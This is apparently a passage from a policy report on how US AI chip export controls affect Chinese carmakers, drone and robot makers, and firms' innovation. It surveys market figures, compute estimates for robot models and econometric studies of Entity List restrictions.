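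The shortage also helps test the claim that losing supplies speeds up Chinese substitutes. Chinese suppliers' share of car chips in China rose from under 5 percent to 10 percent by 2023, and reached about 15 percent for Chinese brands in 2024. The shortage probably did help domestic suppliers, but the gain was modest for such an expensive shock, even though car chips are far easier to make than AI chips and the growth of electric cars was also helping these suppliers.

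The shortage also suggests that most Chinese carmakers would be highly exposed if Washington restricted mature chips, although BYD makes many of its own. Only one of the five largest suppliers of car chips, Texas Instruments, is American, so Europe and Japan would need to take part in such a ban.

### Whether strong factories help China make AI chips

A critic could still object that the exposure test is too narrow. A country that makes millions of good electric cars has engineers, suppliers and money that it might use to build AI chips, and factories where it might use AI. If it did, the controls would matter less in the long run, even though BYD never needed the banned chips.

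BYD's history gives the objection some support. It went from protecting batteries to making power chips and then to designing a 4-nanometre processor. It plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, on AI and related car technology. Wang Jie, a BYD investor quoted by the *21st Century Business Herald*, thinks experience with chip design, manufacturing and reliability testing partly carries over to driving chips. A semiconductor specialist in the same article is more sceptical, arguing that power chips and driving chips are technically different, that only management and vehicle testing carry over, and that a new team has to build the chip's architecture and software from scratch.

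The sceptic seems closer to the truth on the point that matters for the controls. China already has good chip designers, such as those at Huawei. It lacks advanced manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory, and BYD supplies neither. If carmakers lost access to foreign chip factories and turned to SMIC, they could worsen the shortage of AI chips. Putting three A3s in each of a million cars would take three million working dies, twice as many as SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make in 2025, although car dies may be smaller.

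Evidence would support the objection if it showed that large orders from carmakers had led a Chinese factory to improve its 7-nanometre or 5-nanometre production, or that equipment makers had used income from car-chip factories to develop tools for advanced chips. The second is more likely, since mature-chip factories probably account for much of the recent growth in Chinese equipment sales.

AI in factories, apart from robots, needs a different kind of proof. A study would have to show, by comparing similar plants with and without AI, that it reduced defects, stoppages or labour per car. It would also have to identify the chips the software ran on. If a few ordinary chips per plant are enough, China can spread AI through its industry despite the controls. But if the gains require running the largest models constantly in thousands of factories, they depend on the country's supply of inference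 chips, and manufacturers would become more exposed to the controls than they are today.

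## Drones and robots: find where controlled chips enter

Small drones depend even less on controlled chips than BYD's cars do. A quadcopter has four motors with propellers, a battery, a radio, a camera, a satellite receiver and a flight controller, the small computer that keeps the drone level. The flight controller reads motion sensors hundreds or thousands of times a second and adjusts the speed of each motor, which a cheap, mature chip can do.

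When engineers took apart DJI's Mavic Air 2 for the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in 2020, they estimated that its parts cost about $135, a fifth of the retail price. Some of the chips were American, including a Texas Instruments chip that manages the battery and a Qorvo radio amplifier. At Allen's prices, one advanced AI chip costs at least 185 times as much as all of the drone's parts.

### Import limits are not chip controls

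DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker, with about 70 percent of the market by most estimates. The United States restricts it in several ways, which people sometimes confuse with the AI chip controls:

| US measure | Since | Effect on DJI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | December 2020 | Suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods, including ordinary chips |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | October 2022 | The Defense Department may not contract with it |
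| Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | December 2025 | New foreign-made drone models cannot get approval for sale in the United States |

Only the Entity List affects what DJI can buy. The other two measures limit its sales, so a fall in its American revenue would not be evidence that it lacks chips. The effects are easy to confuse because the Pentagon listed DJI in October 2022 (Fan, 2026, *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist*), the same month the first AI chip rule came out.

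The Pentagon listing is also weak public evidence that DJI helps the Chinese military. In August 2026 an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the listing, because the government had given no public reason for believing that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, also report that a wider ban on buying DJI products through third parties takes effect in 2027.

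DJI has remained the largest drone maker through six years on the Entity List. It may have replaced its American parts or bought them through middlemen. Both are much easier with cheap chips that many companies make than with Nvidia's best processors.

The FCC has since extended its limits to robots, adding foreign-made humanoids to the Covered List in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*). Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, says that its main existing products remain on sale but that the United States could bar future models (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* reports that the United States accounted for 13.3 percent of Unitree's 2025 revenue, so even a complete ban would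 leave most of its business intact.

### Drones that choose a target

A military drone needs more computing power if it has to keep going after jamming cuts its radio link. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that the Russian V2U attack drone, which can find and select targets on its own, carries a Chinese minicomputer, made by Leetop, that contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Jetson is Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and other machines.

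The fastest Jetson Orin performs about 275 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is at most 2,200. Like the Orin chips in cars, it is far below the threshold of 4,800. The United States bans sales of such modules to Russia, but the drone had one anyway. The modules are much easier to smuggle than the servers for a large training cluster, because each drone needs only one and a suitcase can hold dozens.

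The AI chip controls could still matter when developers train the software. Suppose that a program needs 100 billion operations to examine one picture, and that training on the picture takes three times as many. Showing the program a million labelled pictures 100 times then takes:

3 × 100 billion × 1 million × 100 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 running at a fifth of its peak 16-bit speed would train an ordinary target-recognition model in under two days. DeepSeek V3's pretraining took about 100,000 times as many operations. Chinese military laboratories can therefore train such models on a few old or smuggled chips. They may find it harder to collect enough pictures of camouflaged vehicles in smoke, rain and darkness.

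Planning for a drone swarm, whose members divide tasks among themselves, could need more computing power. Developers can run millions of simulated battles, or ask a large language model to turn an order into a plan. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and found Chinese military researchers working with DeepSeek's models on such uses. Some patents mentioned A100s, but Reuters could not establish whether the researchers had obtained the chips before the 2022 export ban.

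These researchers can download DeepSeek's models for free, so they benefit from a training run they did not pay for. The controls may therefore affect military software mainly through civilian laboratories. If a chip shortage makes DeepSeek's next model worse, its military users get a worse model too, even if they have all the chips they need to run it.

More information is public about armed ground robots. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed a four-legged "Robot Wolf" in an urban warfare exercise. According to Kharon, a sanctions and supply-chain research company, the broadcaster said the robot could identify and aim at targets by itself, with a human deciding whether to fire. The footage does not show how often the robot picks the wrong target or which chips it uses.

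Kharon also traced an indirect link between the robot's maker and Unitree. Both companies recently made agreements with the same AI firm, Baweitong. Unitree's robots have also taken part in exercises with Chinese soldiers, although the company pledged in 2022 not to weaponise its products. None of this establishes that the Robot Wolf contains Unitree's technology.

### Factory robots and humanoids

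China installed 354,000 factory robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States installed almost 38,500. The federation's earlier *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that around two million robots operate in Chinese factories, about 4.5 times as many as in Japan.

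Most factory robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same seam, and an ordinary industrial computer can control them. Their numbers depend mainly on how much Chinese factories invest. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that car factories installed 38 percent more robots than in 2024, and metal and machinery factories 44 percent more. Foreign suppliers' installations in China rose by 27 percent, compared with 15 percent for Chinese suppliers, whose share of the market fell from 57 to 55 percent.

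Humanoid robots are a much smaller business, and the counts for the first half of 2026 disagree. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports figures from the research firm IDC, and GDN Online (2026) reports those from Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own count, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a claim by a Chinese industry alliance.

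| Count by | Humanoids shipped worldwide | Agibot | Unitree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone | – | – |

IDC has the highest total of the three research firms but the lowest figure for Unitree, so the differences between their counts cannot come only from how many small makers each firm includes. The firms may also define humanoids differently, for example by including or excluding robots with wheels instead of legs. They agree that Chinese makers lead, with IDC putting their share of shipments at 95 percent and Smart Analytics Global at more than 97 percent. In 2025 the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer, according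 to Fortune (2026).

The draft prospectus that Unitree filed before selling shares in Shanghai gives firmer figures for one company. An English translation by saranormous (2026) shows that Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023, 410 in 2024 and 3,551 in the first nine months of 2025. The average price fell from 593,400 yuan to 167,600 yuan, about $23,000. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, to 1.7 billion yuan.

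### What is inside a humanoid

A humanoid robot has a few dozen joints, each usually containing an electric motor, gears that trade speed for force, and electronics that control the current. It also needs a battery, cameras and other sensors, hands, and at least one computer. China's electric car and drone industries already make many of these parts in large numbers, and China produces around 90 percent of the strong rare-earth magnets used in compact motors. Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts of Tesla's Optimus robot would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them.

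American robot makers are therefore exposed to Chinese export controls. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that China's restrictions on magnets had affected Optimus production.

Unitree designs its own motors and gears, but says in its prospectus that imports make up about 20 percent of the materials it buys and warns that US export controls could disrupt them. Kharon inferred from the names of Unitree's suppliers that these imports probably include Nvidia computers, Intel cameras and computer boards, and American and European power chips. A researcher at the Jamestown Foundation told Kharon that the 20 percent figure understates Unitree's dependence on foreign suppliers, because the company also needs important Japanese and German parts.

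As with BYD, most of these foreign parts are legal to buy. The best candidate for a controlled item is the computer that runs the robot's AI. Unitree was an early adopter of Jetson Thor, which Nvidia launched in August 2025, and another Chinese maker, Galbot, showed a humanoid with Thor that month. According to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025), Thor performs 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Simply multiplying by four gives a TPP of 8,280, well above the threshold of 4,800. But Nvidia's figure assumes the shortcut that skips zeros, so the official score is half that:

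TPP = (2,070 ÷ 2) × 4 = 4,140

Thor is thus 14 percent below the threshold. Nvidia's own classifications are consistent with this. A preliminary Nvidia product sheet puts the Thor module in export class 5A992.c, and Nvidia (2025) puts the related car computer in class 4A994.l. Neither is in 3A090, the class for advanced AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote in 2023. Sellers do not usually need a licence to send products in either class to civilian customers in China.

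Waveshare's *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, a sales page from a Shenzhen electronics company, fits this reading. It says Nvidia prohibits sales to Russia, Iran and several other places, and to any company on the Entity List, but it does not mention China. Unitree could therefore buy a Thor, but DJI, which is on the Entity List, could not. The page lists the kit at $5,429, compared with $3,499 at launch, but this is weak evidence of a shortage in China because memory prices have risen worldwide and the kit has 128 GB of memory.

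Many Chinese robots do not need a computer this powerful. Unitree sells the basic version of its G1 humanoid with an ordinary eight-core processor and adds a Jetson Orin only in the version for developers. According to its accounts, the company bought 245 million yuan of electronic components and electrical materials in the first nine months of 2025 and made 24,823 robots, most of them four-legged. That is about 9,900 yuan ($1,400) per robot, including batteries and wiring. A Thor kit alone would have cost two and a half times as much.

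### How much computing a robot model needs

A robot foundation model is a large model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movements. It converts the images and words into tokens, processes them much as a language model does, and produces the next short series of joint movements. The robot makes these movements, takes new images and repeats the process several times a second. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

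The robot part of the training has so far needed little computing power. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained OpenVLA, released in 2024, on 64 A100s in two weeks. Nvidia used about 50,000 H100-hours to train GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, in 2025. World models, which predict what a scene will look like after an action, can need far more. Nvidia trained its Cosmos family of world models on 10,000 H100s over three months, or about 22 million H100-hours if the chips ran the whole time.

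| Model | H100-hours, approximately | Compared with DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 6,800 | 0.2 percent |
| GR00T N1 | 50,000 | 1.8 percent |
| DeepSeek V3 (a language model) | 2.8 million | 100 percent |
| Cosmos, all models | 22 million | nearly 800 percent |

A developer with 1,000 H20s, which Chinese firms could buy legally for most of 2024, would need about two weeks to match the computation used to train GR00T N1. The figures for OpenVLA and GR00T N1 exclude earlier experiments and the computation used to train the models they were built on. But anyone can download a good starting model, and some of the best are Chinese. Unitree, for example, built its UnifoLM-VLA-0 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

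Data is often a tighter limit than chips. Developers trained language models on trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody had a comparable store of robot movements. Unitree said it used only about 340 hours of recordings from real robots to train UnifoLM-VLA-0 to predict actions. Generalist, an American start-up, reported in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours.

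China's large output of robots may help it collect more data. Some humanoids counted as shipments go to centres where staff operate them to record training data. Counterpoint reports that Leju, the fifth-largest maker, supplies several such centres. The recordings may improve later models, though the robots there do no useful work for customers. More chips could replace these recordings only where developers can simulate realistic practice.

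On the few shared tests, Chinese robotics models do not appear to lag far behind American ones. In RoboChallenge, developers submit models that control real robot arms in 30 tabletop tasks. In January 2026, a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI came first, succeeding in about 50 percent of attempts. π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in about 43 percent. But π0.5 was already nine months old, and leading American companies such as Tesla and Figure keep their models private. A Chinese company, Dexmal, also helped set up the test. The result shows that a Chinese model can match a good American one that anyone can download, but it provides little evidence about how Chinese models compare with the best private systems.

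### Performances and useful work

Unitree's robots performed martial arts at China's televised Spring Festival gala in 2026. The company's prospectus describes backflips off a wall and groups of robots changing places at up to 4 metres a second. These are real advances in balance, motors and coordination. But the robots can rehearse on the same stage for weeks, and they do not have to work out what an unfamiliar object is or how to pick it up.

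Training this kind of movement can also take little computing power. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground in about 20 minutes on a single graphics chip, then transferred the skill to a real robot. A gala routine is harder, but a company can train movements in simulation without thousands of H100s. A successful stunt is therefore weak evidence of whether the chip controls work.

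Reliable work in unfamiliar places depends more on the large models. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarizes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeeded at 89.4 percent of tasks in simulation but only 12 percent of household tasks. The household tasks were probably harder as well as less predictable, so leaving the simulator likely explains only part of the gap.

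Unitree gives a similar account in its prospectus. It suggests that the skills from the gala could carry over to factories and homes, but warns investors that humanoids still lack precise hands and cannot adapt well to new situations. It had tested its own large robot model in places such as its factory, but had not yet put the model into its products on a large scale. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the humanoids it sold up to September 2025 about whether it had enough chips to train such a model.

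The customers for humanoid robots are changing slowly. IDC found that about 69 percent of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier. According to Counterpoint, 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 of 22,000 robots worldwide. China installs that many ordinary factory robots about every four days.

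Even these 4,000 may include trials in which staff often step in. To judge a robot's usefulness, a buyer needs to know how often it finishes a task in an unfamiliar place, how fast it works compared with a person, and how many times an hour someone has to help. If Chinese robots did worse on these measures than American ones with similar bodies and amounts of training data, a chip shortage would become a plausible explanation.

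### How large the handicap could be

The AI chip controls probably have almost no effect on small drones, factory robots and the humanoids that Chinese companies now sell. Robot foundation models are more exposed to the controls, but the published training runs are small enough for well-funded Chinese developers to carry out, so any delay so far is probably modest. The effect on military autonomy is harder to judge. Basic target recognition needs few chips, but nobody outside the Chinese armed forces knows how well their systems work or what larger projects they have had to drop.

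The handicap would grow if robot developers moved to much larger models. Generalist reported that its models with a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. Counterpoint also sees developers combining robot models with world models. If a competitive robot had to learn from a world model like Cosmos, its maker would need more computing power than DeepSeek used for V3, and would face the same shortage as a language-model company.

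Unitree is preparing to use more computing power. It plans to spend about $279 million from its share sale on robot models, including the computing equipment to train them. A tenth of that would buy roughly 460 to 1,100 advanced chips at Allen's prices. That many chips could repeat GR00T N1's training in a few days, but even 1,100 would need more than two years to repeat the training of Cosmos.

Chips inside the robots could become a problem sooner. A successor to Thor that was only 16 percent faster would reach a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia might then need a licence or an exception to sell it in China. Washington could also put Unitree on the Entity List, which would cut it off from Thor and many ordinary American parts. Unitree would then be in DJI's position, but with fewer good substitutes for its most powerful onboard computer. An assessor should attribute any resulting delay to the Entity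 List rather than to the AI chip thresholds.

Robots might also rely on data centres to run models too large to fit on board. IDC expects makers to ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030. If that many robots each needed a tenth of an H100 at busy times, they would occupy 75,000 H100s, or about 3 percent of the computing power Chinese firms had at the end of 2025. If each needed a whole H100, they would take up a quarter to a third of that computing power, and robot companies would have to compete for chips with every other user of AI in China.

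## Compare restricted and unrestricted companies statistically

Famous successes such as DeepSeek reveal little about the average company, and even a single company's record can mislead about how the restrictions affected it. Huawei's research and development (R&D) spending grew by 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, the last full year before it went on the Entity List, and then by only 12 percent a year through 2022. Its annual spending still rose by 59 percent between 2018 and 2022, from 101.5 billion yuan to 161.5 billion, which on its own could suggest that the restrictions spurred Huawei to spend more. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), the source of these figures, compares many restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones.

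The usual method for this is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a group of restricted firms and a group of similar unrestricted ones file these numbers of patents a year:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted firms | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Similar unrestricted firms | 80 | 120 | +40 |

effect = change among restricted firms − change among unrestricted firms = 30 − 40 = −10

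The unrestricted firms gained 40 patents a year, and the method assumes that the restricted firms would have gained the same without the restriction, rising from 100 to 140. They reached 130, so the restriction's estimated effect is a loss of 10 patents a year, even though they file more than before and more than the unrestricted firms. The method cancels out lasting differences between the groups, such as the restricted firms' head start of 20 patents, and anything that affects both equally, such as a national patent boom.

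### What the method assumes

The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. This assumption is doubtful here because the US government picks firms for their technology or their customers. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, that the firms on the Entity List had filed many more patents than other Chinese firms before the list's expansion in 2018. Hayakawa and Yang found that productive firms with large subsidies were more likely to be restricted. Such firms might have grown faster than others anyway, and in a simple comparison that growth would look like an effect of the restriction.

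Differences in firm size also complicate the comparison, because the estimated effect can depend on whether change is measured in absolute numbers or percentages. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), the average unrestricted firm had a fifth of the revenue of the average restricted one. Suppose that large restricted firms go from 100 patents to 130 and small unrestricted ones from 20 to 30. If we assume that both groups would have gained the same number of patents without the restriction, it added 20 patents, but if we assume that both would have grown by the same percentage, it cut patents by 13 percent, because 1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.87.

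Researchers reduce these problems by matching. Hayakawa and Yang use each firm's productivity, equipment per worker, state ownership and past subsidies to estimate its chance of being restricted, then pair each restricted firm with an unrestricted one that had nearly the same chance. Researchers can also check whether the two groups' outcomes followed similar trends before the restriction. But no unrestricted firm is comparable to Huawei, and researchers can't match firms on secret evidence about their military work.

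The method also works only if the restrictions do not affect the comparison firms. Cao and colleagues found that the restrictions also reduced patenting by unrestricted Chinese firms in the same technology fields as important restricted ones, and by only slightly less. If restricted firms lose 10 percent of their patents and the comparison firms lose 6 percent, the estimated loss is only about 4 percent, less than half the true figure. Patents rose modestly among other unrestricted firms, in fields whose inventions the restricted fields draw on, perhaps because demand for Chinese technology grew there.

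Patents are also an unreliable measure of invention in China, where firms file some of them to obtain subsidies or please officials. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) examines 2,891 publicly traded manufacturers and tries to separate these filings from those meant to protect real inventions by looking at how many are approved within 18 months. A Chinese patent application can stay secret for up to that long, and a firm that wants to protect a real invention has reason to seek approval before then. After restriction, firms filed about 28 percent more applications, but the share approved within 18 months fell by 3.6 percentage points. The average for all firms was about 9 percent, so a firm that started at that average would go from nine quick approvals in 100 applications to about seven in 128.

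Quick approval is an imperfect measure of quality, because the patent office prioritises industries the government favours. The fall occurred mainly in fields industrial policy does not support, so part of it may reflect those priorities. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that more applications mean more useful inventions.

### Why the studies disagree

The largest positive effects come from an older restriction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 rule on civilian goods that could help the Chinese military. The draft rule covered 77 products, but after public comments and a review, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

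The other studies examine the Entity List. They include work by Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, and by Yu, Wang and Zhang, *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*. The results point in different directions:

| Study | Companies | Years of data | Effect of the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of the controlled or dropped products | 2000–2013 | R&D +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
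| Yu and colleagues | Publicly traded | 2010–2017 | Less innovation at first, more R&D later |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms that patent regularly | 2006–2021 | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | 2013–2022 | R&D intensity +16.58%, little or negative effect on output |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT firms | 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |
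| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Publicly traded manufacturers | 2015–2023 | Applications +28%, fewer quick approvals |
| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36% |

Separating the two kinds of restriction resolves much of the conflict. The 2007 rule restricted ordinary manufacturers' access to particular American products, but they could still buy others. Their imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison firms', and their imports of those products from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other suppliers did not fill the gap. The firms had a problem that research might solve, and they could still pay for that research because their sales fell by only 3.4 percent.

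The Entity List can cut a firm off from nearly all American goods and software, and also discourages joint research. Cao and colleagues found that the entire fall in patents came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners showed no clear loss and may have patented more. The firms with the most valuable stock of earlier patents also lost less. A restriction therefore seems to do the most harm where it breaks up existing research with Americans.

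The 2007 comparison also has weaknesses. The agency kept a product on the list partly because it was militarily useful and hard to buy elsewhere, so the dropped products were not chosen at random. Many of the controlled products were electrical and electronic. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that Chinese makers of computers and telecoms equipment patented more than other industries between 2007 and 2011, the first years of the rule. A boom in electronics might therefore explain part of the increase. When Liu and colleagues matched firms on industry, size and earlier research, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in R&D did not. The patent result is the stronger one, especially as the number of approved patents also rose.

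The 2007 study found that patents related to the controlled products rose by 361 percent among Chinese suppliers of those products, but from a low base. The increase was 0.07 patents per firm a year, from about 0.02, which means 100 suppliers went from about two such patents a year to nine. The study also identified the suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule, so it may leave out firms that tried to replace the American products, failed and stopped selling before then.

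Studies of the Entity List's effect on R&D disagree partly about what to measure. R&D intensity is R&D spending relative to a firm's size, so it rises if the firm shrinks and its spending stays the same. For example, a firm with assets of 100 that spends 10 on R&D has an intensity of 10 percent. If its assets fall by 6 percent, the drop that Hayakawa and Yang found in the year of restriction, its intensity rises to 10.6 percent even though it does no more research. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that earlier studies mistook this kind of rise for an increase in effort.

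That can explain less than half of the 16.58 percent that Hu and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues also tested R&D spending itself and, according to Hayakawa and Yang, found an increase, but they didn't correct for how Washington chooses firms. The lack of matching probably explains the larger part of the disagreement. Hayakawa and Yang's result doesn't prove that R&D stayed flat, because they follow firms only to the year after the restriction, and a modest rise could be too small for their data to detect.

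They did find that government subsidies to restricted firms rose by about 23 percent, with the increase concentrated among firms for which Washington normally refuses licences. Firms whose suppliers could still get licences case by case built up their inventories instead, probably in case the rules tightened. An estimate for either group therefore measures the combined effect of the American restriction and the Chinese response. This is appropriate for judging the policy as a whole, since Beijing might not have paid the extra subsidies without the restrictions, but it does not show how the firms would have managed on their own.

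Studies disagree on whether restricted firms file more or fewer patents, but they agree more on quality. Cao and colleagues count each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it, and find a larger loss when they adjust for quality by how often later patents cite it. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* finds more patents, but it counts applications at the Chinese patent office, where subsidies matter most, and mainly covers restrictions imposed after Beijing had begun to push harder for self-reliance. Hu and colleagues find more research effort without more output. These results are consistent with restricted firms putting more into research, or at least into patent filings, and getting less out of it.

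### Smaller companies, but no innovation result

Albertson and colleagues provide the best evidence of financial damage. Besides the falls in revenue, employment and total assets, they found that cash fell by 51 percent and intangible assets by 61 percent. They found no significant change in profit or solvency (the ability to pay debts). The fall in revenue grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, though the five-year figure is based only on firms restricted before 2020.

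The paper does not estimate innovation. Intangible assets include patents, but also licences, software and goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another), so their fall does not show that firms invented less. Research might have suffered less than the rest of the business. If revenue falls by 58 percent and R&D spending stays the same, R&D rises to 2.4 times its former share of revenue, which could make a badly damaged company look more inventive than before.

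The choice of firms probably affects the size of the estimated losses. Albertson and colleagues started with 1,227 Chinese entries on the Entity List but had enough financial data for only 149 firms. They required at least three years of data after the restriction, so firms that quickly went bankrupt are missing, and the finding on solvency applies only to survivors. Hayakawa and Yang, who found a much smaller fall in assets, covered a shorter period and studied firms listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Such firms may find it easier to raise money. They also counted an unlisted company as restricted if another company in its business group was on the Entity List. If those unlisted companies could still buy American goods, including them would make the average effect look smaller.

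Restricted firms could also have lost a lot of revenue without running short of parts, because customers may have avoided them for fear of late deliveries or trouble with the US government. Albertson and colleagues cannot separate this effect from the loss of American components.

### Copies of open models

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about AI. It measures forks, which are copies of a project that programmers make in order to work on it, on the code-sharing website GitHub. It compares forks of language-model projects in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. Forks attributed to China rose by 0.143 per project a week, and those attributed to the United States by 0.012. The difference of 0.131 is about one additional fork of each project every seven or eight weeks.

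They see this as consistent with Chinese developers turning to open models when access to foreign chips became less certain. The timing alone cannot show that, for several reasons:

- One of the events was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which funds American chipmaking and is not an export control.
- DeepSeek released V3 in the weeks after the rule of 2 December 2024. Programmers had an obvious reason to copy open models that month, whatever Washington did.
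- The baseline is the week before each event. For the rule of 7 October 2022, that week largely coincides with China's National Day holiday, when programmers probably copied less.

The division between the countries is also very rough. Jin and colleagues did not know where each programmer was, so they counted forks made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records times in UTC. If they used those times unchanged, a fork made in Paris during working hours counts as Chinese, and so does one made in New York before early afternoon. The figures also do not depend on where a project comes from, so a Chinese programmer's copy of Meta's Llama counts towards the Chinese total.

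Jin and colleagues also report that China published more papers on saving computing power, relative to the United States, after October 2022. This could support the argument that scarcity led to greater efficiency, but their measure is the number of Chinese papers minus the number of American ones. That difference would rise for almost any topic if China's total output of AI papers grew faster than America's, and they show that it did. The share of each country's AI papers that deals with efficiency would be a better test.

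### American suppliers

The capability gap also depends on how the controls affect American companies. If chipmakers lose so much revenue in China that they cut research, American AI could slow down too. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, estimates that restrictions on selected Chinese customers cost their American suppliers $130 billion in market value. Profits, employment and bank lending also fell, because the suppliers struggled to find other customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions have real costs for U.S. companies, report finds* gives the loss per affected supplier as $857 million, which implies about 150 suppliers.

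These losses are real but do not measure innovation. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn and can change quickly. Nvidia alone lost more than four times as much in one trading session after DeepSeek released R1. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed report's authors, accepts that the controls reduce sales but argues that a company's position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that the greater danger is foreign suppliers taking over the lost sales.

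CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries, grouped by whether they told investors that the controls affected them. After Huawei's listing in 2019, R&D spending rose by about 30 percent in both groups. After the October 2022 rule, it rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others, comparing two years before with two years after.

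Difference-in-differences would put the effect of the 2022 controls on research spending at 68 − 27 = +41 percentage points, but hardly anyone believes that losing Chinese customers made American chip companies spend so much more. ChatGPT appeared the month after the rule, and the companies the rule affected were those selling AI chips and the machines to make them. CSIS itself names the AI boom as a likely explanation. The comparison is good evidence that the controls did not make research at these companies collapse, but it cannot show whether they would have spent even more with Chinese sales.

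Losing AI chip sales may have cost Nvidia little while it could sell every chip it made to someone else. Suppliers of less scarce products had more to lose. American firms may also have lost joint research. Cao and colleagues found no overall change in patenting by American firms in the restricted fields, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents afterwards.

### Why this says little about frontier AI

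The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 apply to all of China, so there are no unrestricted Chinese companies to compare with restricted ones. This comparison is possible in the Entity List studies because the US government restricted only some firms, but that also means the studies estimate the effect of a different policy. DeepSeek and Moonshot could still buy ordinary American parts and software, and they mainly lacked the best chips. Albertson and colleagues state that they did not study the controls on AI chips.

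Most of the data also end too early. Chinese firms could buy H800s legally until late 2023, and of the seven studies of Chinese companies in the table, only the one by Albertson and colleagues has data from after that year. Many of the firms in these studies make electronics, vehicles or machinery. DeepSeek and Moonshot were private companies, so samples of publicly traded companies exclude them.

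Even a current sample of AI laboratories would need measures other than patents and R&D spending. Patent counts can understate innovation, because patents become public after a long delay and a laboratory can release an excellent model without filing any. R&D spending can overstate it. If a shortage raises the price of computing power by 50 percent, a laboratory that runs the same experiments as before will spend more on research, and researchers might mistake the increase for more innovation.

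The November 2026 rule on renting chips should allow a better comparison, because Chinese laboratories differ in their exposure to it. The number of laboratories is small, but it can be enough if the pattern is clear. Suppose four of eight laboratories relied heavily on rented chips, and those four had the longest delays. There are 70 ways to choose four laboratories out of eight, so if neither the rule nor anything else, such as the safeguards against copying, made the two groups' delays differ systematically, this pattern would have a 1 in 70 chance of occurring.
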